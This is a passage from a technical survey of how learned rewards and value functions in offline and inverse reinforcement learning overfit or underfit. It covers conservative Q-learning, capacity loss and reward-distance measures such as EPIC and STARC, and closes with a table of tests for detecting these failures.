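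At intersection C, the left turn has a value of 5 and the right turn a value of 1, so the Boltzmann model gives the left turn a probability of 98%. The penalty pushes the left turn's value down and the right turn's value up, each with a strength of 0.98α. No recorded step contains the left turn, so no TD term opposes the push on it. Once its value falls to −2, its probability is below 5% and the push is close to zero. The target at B then comes from the right turn, so the error no longer spreads.

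For actions that do appear in the log, the penalty depends on how often they appear. If a table stores a separate value for each state and action, Kumar and colleagues' analysis gives each updated value as

$$Q(s,a)=\text{TD target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where π_β is the action's share of the recorded choices and μ is the probability with which the penalty selects it, which is high for actions with high Q-values. Suppose an action accounts for 10% of the recorded choices in a state, but its high value gives it a μ of 90%. The penalty lowers its value by 8α and raises the other action's value by 0.89α. Averaged over the recorded choices, the two adjustments cancel. CQL thus avoids underrating the recorded behaviour as a whole, but it heavily penalises an action that is both good and rare.

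### Average values that rise and then fall

Kumar and colleagues define overfitting in offline reinforcement learning as a very low training loss with a poor return, meaning that the policy collects little reward in the real environment. They define underfitting as a high training loss with a poor return. The log does not contain the new policy's return, and they cite studies in which methods for estimating it were unreliable, so they looked for a sign of overfitting that they could compute from the log.

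Their sign is the average Q-value of the recorded states and actions. In a CQL run that overfits, this average first rises and then falls. The rise occurs because Q-values start near zero and grow as information about rewards travels backwards. To see when they can fall, let f_k be the average after k rounds of updates and r̄ the average recorded reward per step. Since the penalty cancels out on average,

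$$f_{k+1}-f_k=\bar r-(1-\gamma)f_k+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\hat a}Q_k(s,\hat a)-Q_k(s,a)\Big]$$

The last term is never negative, because the best action's value is at least as high as the recorded action's. The average can therefore fall only if f_k exceeds r̄/(1 − γ), the average value of the recorded behaviour. With a mean reward of 0.02 per step and γ = 0.95, this threshold is 0.4.

The average predicted value can start to fall only once the network assigns a higher value to its policy than to the recorded behaviour. Such a policy often chooses actions that are rare in the log, and these receive the heaviest penalty. As their values drop, the training targets fall too, which lowers the average. Eventually the recorded actions have the highest values in most states, so the policy goes back to imitating the recorded behaviour, even if that behaviour was poor.

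Small datasets probably encourage this because camera images almost never repeat exactly. A flexible network can treat each image as a separate state with only one recorded action, much as it could fit each state's ten choices separately in the Boltzmann example. A network that pools similar images treats them as roughly the same situation, in which other actions were also recorded.

Kumar and colleagues recommend using the policy saved at the peak. This is more practical than early stopping in Li and Burdick's experiment, where finding the peak required the true reward. But the derivation assumes a table of values, and it shows only when a fall is possible, not that every fall harms the policy. Kumar and colleagues call their guidelines heuristic and warn that too large an α produces the same rise and fall. They also warn that the sign does not apply to offline algorithms that keep the policy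 close to the data without lowering the values used in later targets.

### Robots that overfitted and robots that underfitted

Kumar and colleagues first tested this sign of overfitting on a simulated robot arm that worked from camera images. The arm earned a reward of 1 only for completing its task, either putting an object in a tray or taking one out of a drawer. The training data came from scripted controllers that often failed, in sets of 50, 100, 500 or 10,000 trajectories. With the smaller sets, the average Q-value rose and then fell, and the evidence of overfitting was clearest with 50 and 100 trajectories. The policies saved near the peak performed close to the best in each run.

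They then added an information bottleneck to the runs with 100 trajectories. It replaces the network's internal description of each state with a random sample from a normal distribution, and a penalty pulls all these distributions towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how much detail the network can keep about each image. The average Q-value stopped falling, and performance improved and remained stable. Dropout and a penalty on squared weights also helped, but a penalty on the weights' absolute values did not help at any of the three strengths tested.

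All these runs used α = 1. When Kumar and colleagues varied it, their rule for choosing a policy worked reasonably well for α between 0.1 and 10. With no penalty, the Q-values grew without limit, as in the example with shared weights. At α = 50, CQL was close to pure imitation, and no saved policy from the run performed well.

In the next test, a real robot had to pick up an object and place it in a tray. It learned from 200 trajectories of a noisy scripted controller that succeeded 35% of the time. The average Q-value again rose and then fell, and the rule selected the policy from epoch 50, just after the peak. The table shows how many of nine trials succeeded at each stage.

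| Training epoch | Successes without the bottleneck | Successes with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7/9 | 3/9 |
| 75 | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| 100 | 4/9 | 7/9 |
| 200 | 2/9 | 7/9 |

With nine trials, the drop from seven successes to four could easily be chance. The drop from seven to two is harder to attribute to chance, and it matches the simulations. The bottleneck helped mainly by making the choice of stopping point matter less after epoch 75. Kumar and colleagues write that all four bottleneck policies succeeded seven or eight times, but their table lists three successes at epoch 50. The best policy with the bottleneck had only one more success than the best without it.

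Two other real tasks needed the opposite remedy. A different robot had to put a lid on a pot or open a drawer, and a person recorded 100 trajectories for each task by steering the arm. The average Q-value did not fall, but the TD error remained large, which indicated underfitting. Kumar and colleagues enlarged the policy network from three convolutional layers to nine. The TD error fell, and successes out of 12 attempts rose from 0 to 9 with the lid and from 0 to 8 with the drawer.

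These tasks had half as many trajectories as the task where overfitting occurred, so no one could have chosen the right remedy from the number of trajectories alone. Each trajectory was 80 steps long instead of 15, giving 8,000 recorded steps compared with 3,000. The tasks, robots and demonstrators also differed. The extra layers were in the policy, so the results do not show that a larger Q-network would have helped.

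Kumar and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with more varied data, training on 5,000 trajectories with between 1 and 35 kinds of object. With ten or more kinds, the TD error was between 1 and 2. Over a 30-step horizon, such errors could add up to between 30 and 60, although the values of any two policies could differ by at most 30. Combining a larger policy network with a regulariser on the Q-network improved performance with 10, 20 and 35 kinds of object.

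### Larger critics and better targets

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied the width of the Q-network from 256 to 4,096 units per layer. Their agents learned online, adding new experience to a growing store and training on batches drawn from it. The researchers measured the TD error on both the stored steps and held-out steps from the same distribution.

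In a crawling task for a simulated humanoid robot, larger networks had lower training and held-out errors. Increasing the batch size, the number of steps that contribute to each update, generally reduced the training error for networks of every size. With 256 or 512 units, however, larger batches eventually left the held-out error unchanged or increased it. Fu and colleagues call this problem *TD-overfitting*. Larger networks could use larger batches before it occurred.

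They suggest that a small network has to use the same internal features for many situations, so fitting the targets for some steps changes its predictions for others. These changed predictions then become targets when the copy catches up with the network. Updates from a large batch are less noisy and follow the current targets more closely than updates from a small batch, so they do more harm when the targets are poor.

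To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues trained a second, passive critic, which fitted the main network's targets but did not influence them. When the main network had 512 units, even a passive critic with 2,048 units had a high held-out error, which fell slowly or rose during training. When the main network had 2,048 units, passive critics with 512 or 1,024 units fitted its targets fairly well, and their held-out error fell. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the size of the network fitting them. Shrinking the main network, which is the usual response to overfitting, would have made the problem worse.

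This result does not transfer directly to a fixed set of demonstrations, because an online agent that overrates an action will probably try it and record the result. Each agent also collected its own data, so networks of different sizes learned from somewhat different experience. A low held-out TD error does not guarantee correct values either, since the error was zero in the depot example when the values were badly wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies gave mixed results on measuring overfitting in online learning, although held-out error was a useful guide in their own experiments.

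### Why parameter count can mislead

A network's size limits what it can represent, but training may leave it able to learn much less than that limit. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that must fit one set of targets after another, as TD learning requires. They labelled 1,000 images of handwritten digits with the outputs of a randomly initialised network. They trained each network on these labels for a fixed time, then replaced the labels with those from another random network and continued from the same weights, for 30 rounds in all. Small networks became steadily worse at fitting new labels, while networks with about a million parameters became better at it.

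Lyle and colleagues then took networks from various stages of training on Atari games and trained each one for 50,000 steps to fit random targets. In most games, the later networks fit the targets modestly worse on average. In games with few rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, some networks' features became almost identical for all states, so changing the final layer alone could no longer give those states different values. In games where one agent scored below humans, it usually ended with less than half the human score if its features had collapsed in this way, although varied features did not guarantee a good score.

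These agents learned online, but the targets also keep changing when a network trains on a fixed log. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that TD learning can give different states and actions similar internal features, even in very large networks. The regulariser they used with many kinds of object penalises similarity between the features of successive states. It is meant to widen the range of functions the network can fit, whereas most regularisers narrow it.

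Later work confirms that adding parameters alone can worsen performance. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary critics with 33 million and 139 million parameters performed much worse than smaller ones in most architectures on two simulated running tasks. The drop was largest in networks without residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. Dynamic sparse training, which uses only a subset of the connections and changes that subset during training, gave the best results at large sizes. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency in wider and deeper critics and proposes restricting how each update can change the weights. Fu and colleagues used residual networks with built-in regularisation, which may explain why their larger critics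 kept improving.

### Values that depend on the scenery

A value network can also predict accurately by relying on details that are irrelevant to choosing an action. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a fixed set of levels from video games that can generate unlimited levels. In one game, the player earns 10 points on reaching a goal that always lies to the right. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of objects but different backgrounds, and the trained agent takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the starting positions are worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The right first move is the same in both, but the network can predict their different values only from the background.

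An agent trained on 200 levels gave the two starts different values. Along one level, its predicted value rose almost in a straight line with each step, as if it were calculated from the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. The first agent's predictions are correct on its training levels, but a new level with the same background could be any length. A network trained on recorded trajectories could similarly learn to recognise a particular route from its scenery and recall how long it took.

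Raileanu and Fergus also trained agents on six sets of levels, ranging in size from 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels had a higher value loss at the end of training and scored better on new levels, so a lower value loss went with worse generalisation. The comparison does not prove that memorised values harmed the policies, because the number of levels could affect the value loss and the scores independently.

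Raileanu and Fergus's redesigned agent is better evidence. In the original agent, one network produced both the policy and the value estimate, so features learned for the value could influence the choice of action. Raileanu and Fergus gave the value a separate network and trained the policy network to predict how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, a quantity that depends less on the length of the level. On a scale where the original agent scores 100, the new one scored 162 on unseen levels, compared with 152 for the strongest rival. On the training levels, the rival scored higher, 145 to 131. The separate value network still appeared to count steps, but this no longer hurt the policy. Separating the policy from the value estimate is harder when the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

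In the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) traces some memorisation to the start of training, when the targets have little structure. A network that fits these targets may keep treating similar states as unrelated. Lyle recommends distillation, in which a fresh network learns to copy the trained one and so never has to fit the early targets.

### Larger networks and larger logs

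Enlarging the network has helped less in recent experiments with fixed datasets than in Fu and colleagues' online experiments. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) provides the clearest comparison. Very deep networks greatly improved agents that learned online to reach specified goals, but in preliminary tests with fixed data, extra depth brought little benefit and networks with four layers often had the highest success rate. The method trains its critic to recognise which future states follow from an action and does not use TD targets, so unstable targets cannot be the only reason larger networks help less offline. A better network also helps an online agent collect better data, but an offline agent's data are fixed.

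A larger log may not be enough either. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing offline algorithms on difficult simulated robot tasks, using datasets of up to a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual size, and found that the algorithms still scaled poorly. The paper attributes this partly to small biases in the targets that accumulate over long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.01 at every step can add up to 1, as much as the reward for completing one of Kumar and colleagues' tasks.

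Methods that shortened the effective horizon scaled much better. A common one adds up the recorded rewards over, say, ten steps before using the network's own estimate. A reward 100 steps away then passes through ten estimated targets instead of 100. However, those ten steps reflect the recorded actions, which may be worse than the ones the new policy would choose.

### When good coverage is not enough

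Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a log covering every relevant state and action does not, in general, make offline learning safe, even if the network can represent the correct values exactly. Extrapolation error from missing states and actions is therefore not the only risk. Their demanding definition of coverage requires the log to contain every state and action at least a fixed fraction as often as any policy could encounter it at any given step.

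The proof uses a choice between two options. The first has a known value of 0.375, ignoring discounting. The second leads to one of very many rooms, chosen at random, where the agent may win a prize worth 1. The log covers all the rooms equally, including some that the second option never leads to. These unreachable rooms sometimes have a third outcome instead of the prize. There are two possible worlds.

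| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize in a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome in an unreachable room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Prizes across all rooms | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third outcomes across all rooms | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The first option is better in World 1 and the second in World 2, but the overall frequencies are the same in both worlds. A learner needs several records of the same room to tell the worlds apart. If a room has produced a prize once, it must be reachable, and the learner can tell from further visits whether its chance of a prize is 1/4 or 1/2. With a million rooms and 1,000 recorded visits, the expected number of pairs of visits to the same room is only about 0.5. The log also records some moves from the start into reachable rooms, but these help only if the same rooms are visited again.

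Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The learner in their example chooses between only two value functions, one correct in each possible world, so excess capacity does not cause the difficulty. They also prove a slightly weaker result for logs that contain only states an agent could reach. Both are worst-case results, and most real logs are probably less misleading.

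Two stronger assumptions are known to avoid the problem. One is *completeness*, which requires that applying the Bellman equation to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. Adding a single function to the candidates can violate this condition, so a larger network is not necessarily closer to meeting it. The other is stronger coverage, which requires the log to include every state that could follow from any state and action, in proportion to how likely it is to follow. In the example, the log would have to include the state reached by the third outcome. The reward there is 1/3 in World 1 and 1 in World 2, so a single record of that reward would show which option is better.

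## How to detect overfitting in a learned reward or value

The least demanding test uses only the recorded trajectories. A researcher withholds some of them, fits the network to the rest, and checks how much probability the network assigns to the withheld actions. More demanding tests require a simulator, a second environment or a trusted reward for comparison, but they detect failures that cannot be found with withheld trajectories alone.

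### Testing on withheld recordings

The usual measure is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each recorded action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Guessing evenly between two actions gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that assigns the agent's true choice probabilities has an expected loss equal to the entropy of those choices, and no model can have a lower expected loss on new choices. For an agent that takes the better of two actions with probability 0.8, this minimum is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

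Suppose again that the recordings contain ten choices in each state. A network that pools 100 such states has a loss of about 0.50 on both the training and held-out sets. A network that fits every state separately has a lower average training loss, about 0.44, because it fits chance as well as preference. Its expected held-out loss is infinite, because it gives the other action a probability of zero in the 10.7% of states where all ten choices agree. Keeping every probability at or above 0.01 reduces this loss to about 0.58.

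A training loss of 0.44 is not suspicious by itself, because nobody knows the entropy of a real driver's choices. A researcher can detect overfitting from the held-out loss, provided they withhold whole trajectories rather than single steps, which have near-copies in the training data.

Withheld trajectories from the same driver still contain her habits, such as taking the old ring road. Withholding all of one driver's routes can expose such a habit if the other drivers behave differently. Withholding a district or a city tests whether the predictions hold in new places. If there are only a few drivers or districts, the researcher can withhold each in turn and average the results. Li and Burdick, who trained on all their surgical experts, could have tested their network on unseen experts this way.

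In comparison data, the same trajectory may appear in several pairs, so the training set must exclude every pair that contains a withheld trajectory. When the comparisons are between written answers, the researcher should withhold all the answers to a prompt together.

The number of withheld trajectories also limits the precision of the test. In the example, the loss per choice has a standard deviation of about 0.55. Twenty routes of 50 steps contain 1,000 choices, which would give a standard error of 0.018 if the losses were independent. If the losses within each route were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 0.12, larger than the difference between 0.58 and 0.50. Real routes lie between these extremes, so error bars should come from the variation between whole trajectories. A researcher who uses the withheld set to choose a network or a stopping time also needs a third set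 for the final score, because the chosen network's score on the withheld set will be partly due to luck.

### Varying the size of the network and the amount of data

Researchers can train networks of several sizes on, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 trajectories, repeat each combination with different random starting weights, and test all the networks on the same withheld trajectories. This is more informative than a single training run, which does not show whether a smaller network would have done better.

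In the earlier example with two groups of states, the agent takes the better action 95% of the time in half of the 100 states and 65% of the time in the other half. A large model fits each state separately but keeps every action's probability at or above 0.01. A small model gives the better action the same probability in every state. The best possible loss is 0.42.

| Visits per state | Large model, training | Large model, held-out | Small model, both |
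|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

As data accumulate, the large model's training loss rises because chance patterns become harder to fit, while its held-out loss falls. The small model's loss stays at 0.50, so it is better than the large model with five visits but worse with 100. With ten visits, which model is better depends on the minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the large model's held-out loss is 0.51, so the small model is better.

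Held-out loss that keeps falling as trajectories are added suggests that sampling noise was the problem, while loss that levels off well above what a larger network achieves suggests underfitting. If every network levels off at the same high loss, the agent may be unpredictable, or the inputs may lack something the agent can see.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
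| High | High | Network too restricted, training too short, or very random behaviour | Try a larger network and longer training |
| Low | High | Fitted noise, or withheld recordings of a different kind | Compare withheld trajectories from familiar and unfamiliar demonstrators |
| Low | Low | Good predictions on this kind of data | Test the reward or value outside the recordings |
| High | Low | Easier withheld recordings, or dropout or penalties counted only in the training loss | Recalculate both losses in the same way on a new split |

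### Why a small average error can allow a large loss

A low loss on both the training and test sets still leaves much of the reward untested, because the recorded choices do not determine it everywhere. Even when a researcher can check the learned rewards against true ones, a test set supports conclusions only about its own distribution of data, and optimising the reward necessarily changes that distribution, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out.

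A delivery robot can wait in yard A, where the true reward is 1 per step, or in yard B, where it is 0. Only one recorded step in 10,000 takes place in yard B. The network's reward is correct everywhere except in yard B, where it is 2, so the average error over the recorded steps is only 2/10,000 = 0.0002. A new policy that optimises this reward will still go to yard B and stay there. The policy's *regret* is the difference in true value between the best policy and the one that the learned reward produces. With γ = 0.9, waiting in yard A is worth 10 and waiting in yard B is worth 0, so the regret is 10 (ignoring the journey).

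How far the average error limits the regret depends on how much the new policies' behaviour differs from the data. Let ε be the average absolute error on the data. Let K be the largest factor by which either the truly best policy or the learned reward's best policy visits any transition more often than the data do, counting later steps at their discounted weight. Then

$$\text{regret}\le \frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

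The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward can both underrate the best policy and overrate the worse one. In the example, K is 10,000, so the bound is 40 and does not rule out the actual loss of 10. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error would have to be below 0.000005. If yard B never appears in the data, K is infinite and no average error gives a guarantee.

The bound is much more useful when the new policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour. For example, a policy that may visit each place no more than 100 times as often as it appears in the data can spend at most 1% of its time in yard B. This is one reason the same reward network can be safe for slightly improving a policy but unsafe for training one from scratch.

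### Extra checks for value networks

The held-out TD error can be zero while the values are wrong, as in the depot example, where intersection A had a value of 4.05 instead of 0.81. A range check would have caught this error, because the driver can collect a reward of 1 only once, so no correct value can exceed 1. More generally, if rewards never exceed r_max, no correct value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ). Predicted values can also be compared with the recorded returns. A value above the drivers' return may be correct, since the learned policy may be better than theirs, but a large excess needs an explanation. In conservative Q-learning, an average Q-value that rises and then falls is another warning sign.

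If the policy can be run safely, the most direct check is to compare the value the network predicts at the start of each episode with the discounted reward the policy then collects. This tests the actions the policy takes, including those missing from the log.

### Altering the inputs

A researcher who has the network but no simulator can still examine which inputs affect its output. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) does this for reward networks trained directly on the true rewards of expert behaviour, an easier task than inferring a reward from actions alone.

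In Michaud and colleagues' first environment, an agent moved around a small grid towards a goal block that appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The network received an image from before each move and another from after it. Michaud and colleagues calculated a *saliency map*, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image, although the first was needed to see where the goal had been.

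This suggested that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if it was not. The rule works in the training environment because the agent hides the block when it reaches the goal. To test this, the researchers constructed transitions that never occurred in training. When they removed the block, the output was close to 1. When they added a second block and the agent reached the first, the output was close to 0. With many blocks, the output was strongly negative.

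A test on withheld trajectories would not have found this shortcut, because the shortcut gives nearly correct rewards throughout the original environment. In a new environment with a goal in each corner, the network's rewards were quite wrong, but policies trained on them earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers note that an object that removed every goal block would be much more dangerous, because the learned reward would encourage the agent to seek it out.

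They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest. Blurring different parts of the screen showed that the network relied on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead. Hiding the score left the Breakout rewards unchanged but made the Seaquest rewards very noisy.

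| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

The learned Seaquest reward relied on the score display, but hiding the score did not make its policies worse relative to policies trained on the true reward. They reached 58% of the true-reward policies' return with the score hidden and 41% with it shown. Saliency maps are therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how a policy will behave. A large change in the reward's output may leave the best policy unchanged, while a small one may alter it completely if it reverses the order of the two best states.

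### Training a new policy on the finished reward

The next test is to freeze the reward network and train a new policy on it from random starting weights. This requires a simulator and a way to judge the resulting behaviour, either a known true reward or people who can recognise good performance. When the true reward is known, researchers often report the expected value difference, which is the true value lost by following the new policy.

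McKinney and colleagues used this test on rewards learned from comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The original policy trained alongside the reward network and supplied the trajectories for comparison. The researchers varied this policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but always used 2,000 comparisons. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Training the original policies for longer improved them but made the new policies worse.

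Their explanation is that a well-trained original policy mostly produces good running, so the comparisons contain little about poor running or the transition between the two. A new policy starts with poor running, so it gets little useful guidance. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the comparisons from one of the longest runs, which were concentrated at high true rewards. Withheld comparisons from the same collection would have the same gap, so they probably would not reveal the problem.

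A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and the reward networks sometimes assigned high rewards there by accident. Over 20 repetitions with a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. A single retraining run can therefore succeed by luck. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

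Averaging helps because separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes where they have no data. If their errors are independent, averaging five networks divides the typical error by √5 ≈ 2.2. Averaging does not remove an error that the networks share, such as a preference for the ring road.

The length of retraining matters too. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used comparisons to train a network to correct flawed rewards written by people. New policies trained on the corrected rewards with different random seeds came close to the best achievable performance in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. With longer training, performance held up in the traffic simulation and improved in the pandemic one. In the insulin simulation, it eventually deteriorated when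 training continued far beyond the length used while correcting the reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the correction. This is sensible advice for using such a reward, but a test should train policies for longer. A defect may appear only after long training, and a stronger learning algorithm might expose it sooner.

A new policy can perform poorly because the reward is bad or because the learning algorithm failed. To distinguish these causes, the researcher can train a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. Another check, which does not require the true reward, is to score both the original and the new policy with the frozen reward network. If the new policy behaves worse and scores lower, the algorithm has failed to find behaviour that the reward ranks higher, perhaps because the reward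 gives too little guidance. If the new policy behaves worse but scores higher, the reward ranks the two policies wrongly.

A new policy can also perform well when the learned reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears to have learned the right preferences. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst choice. A *transfer test* can reveal such errors by training the new policy in a changed environment, for example with different starting positions or a blocked road. It reveals them only if the wrong ranking affects what the agent does in that environment.

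### Measuring the distance between rewards

If the true reward is available, a researcher can compare it with the learned one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other is a poor comparison, because doubling every reward creates a large difference without changing the best policy, while multiplying tiny rewards by −1 creates a small difference but reverses every preference.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores harmless differences. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

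$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting this average cancels the change. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is

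$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Because it is based on correlation, it is unaffected by scale or constant shifts.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using transitions from random movement, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in another with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better.

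| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
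| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, large distances coincided with poor returns in both mazes. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches this spot and the expert almost never does, so the measured distance is tiny when the transitions come from either one alone. The mixture reaches it more often, because the expert's moves get the point around the wall and the random moves then carry it off course. The Mirage reward is much like yard B and shows why the choice of transitions can matter more than the choice of formula.

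EPIC also comes with a limit on regret. For finite sets of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither reward's best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the sample. An evenly spread sample guarantees only that K is no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 10,000 states and 81 actions, that is 8.1 billion, so the guarantee may have no practical force.

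Spreading the sample evenly creates another difficulty with learned rewards, because EPIC's random pairs of states include impossible moves. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A network has seen nothing like this in training, so its output is arbitrary, and the EPIC distance may be large because of rewards that no policy can collect. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose moves that are possible or nearly so. They report that it predicted policy performance better than EPIC in two simulated environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly also requires every transition, so it is feasible only in small environments.

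Both distances count S′-redistribution as a difference. Suppose an action leads to a clear road or a blocked one with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 in both cases, and another gives 100 for the clear road and −100 for the blocked one. Both average 0, so they rank all policies the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that such changes alone can make the EPIC distance between two rewards arbitrarily close to 1.

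Skalse and colleagues' distances, called STARC, ignore S′-redistribution as well. One version adjusts each reward to

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities and V^π is the value under any fixed policy, such as random movement. It then rescales the adjusted rewards and measures how far apart they are. The researchers prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret, relative to the range of possible returns. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

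That advantage applies to only one set of transition probabilities. If the road later becomes clear 60% of the time, the action's average reward is 0 under the first reward function and 20 under the second. STARC would then have to be recalculated, whereas EPIC already distinguishes the two functions. STARC is therefore better for evaluating a reward in a known environment, though EPIC is the more conservative choice when the environment may change.

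Estimates in large environments can also be inaccurate. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance was 0. Their estimate for the exactly opposite reward was 1.71, and the estimates ranked the rewards in the expected order. Such estimates may therefore be good enough to rank several learned rewards but not to decide whether one is acceptable.

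Outside simulations, the true reward is usually unknown, so Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This evidence is weak if the rewards share a source of error. For example, ten networks trained on the same driver's routes may all be wrong about the ring road in the same way. Disagreement is more informative. If networks with different random starting weights fit the recordings equally well but assign very different rewards to plausible transitions outside them, the recordings do not determine the reward for those transitions.

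### What each test needs, catches and misses

| Test | What it needs | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action likelihood on withheld trajectories | Demonstrations | Fitted sampling noise | The demonstrator's habits and wrong rewards elsewhere |
| Action likelihood for withheld demonstrators or environments | Several demonstrators or environments | Personal habits and reliance on local details | Shared habits and rewards that behaviour does not reveal |
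| Sweep over network size and number of trajectories | Enough data for subsets and many training runs | Underfitting, and noise that more data would remove | Anything the held-out score itself misses |
| Discriminator on unseen expert trajectories | Withheld demonstrations and a competent learner | Memorised demonstrations | Poor guidance far from the demonstrations |
| Held-out TD error | Logged rewards and transitions | Poor fit to the network's targets | Wrong targets |
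| Trend in the average Q-value | A log and training with conservative Q-learning | A policy falling back on the recorded behaviour | Errors that do not affect the average |
| Range of predicted values | Known limits on the reward | Impossible values | Wrong but possible values |
| Saliency maps and altered inputs | The network and an idea of which inputs should matter | Shortcuts | Whether a shortcut will change the policy |
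| New policy in the same environment | A simulator and a way to judge behaviour | Misleading rewards and weak guidance | Errors in states the new policy does not reach |
| New policy in a changed environment | A second environment as well | Wrong preferences that the original environment hid | Errors that this particular change does not expose |
| Distance from a trusted reward | The trusted reward and a broad sample of transitions | Wrong rewards, without training a policy | Errors on transitions missing from the sample |
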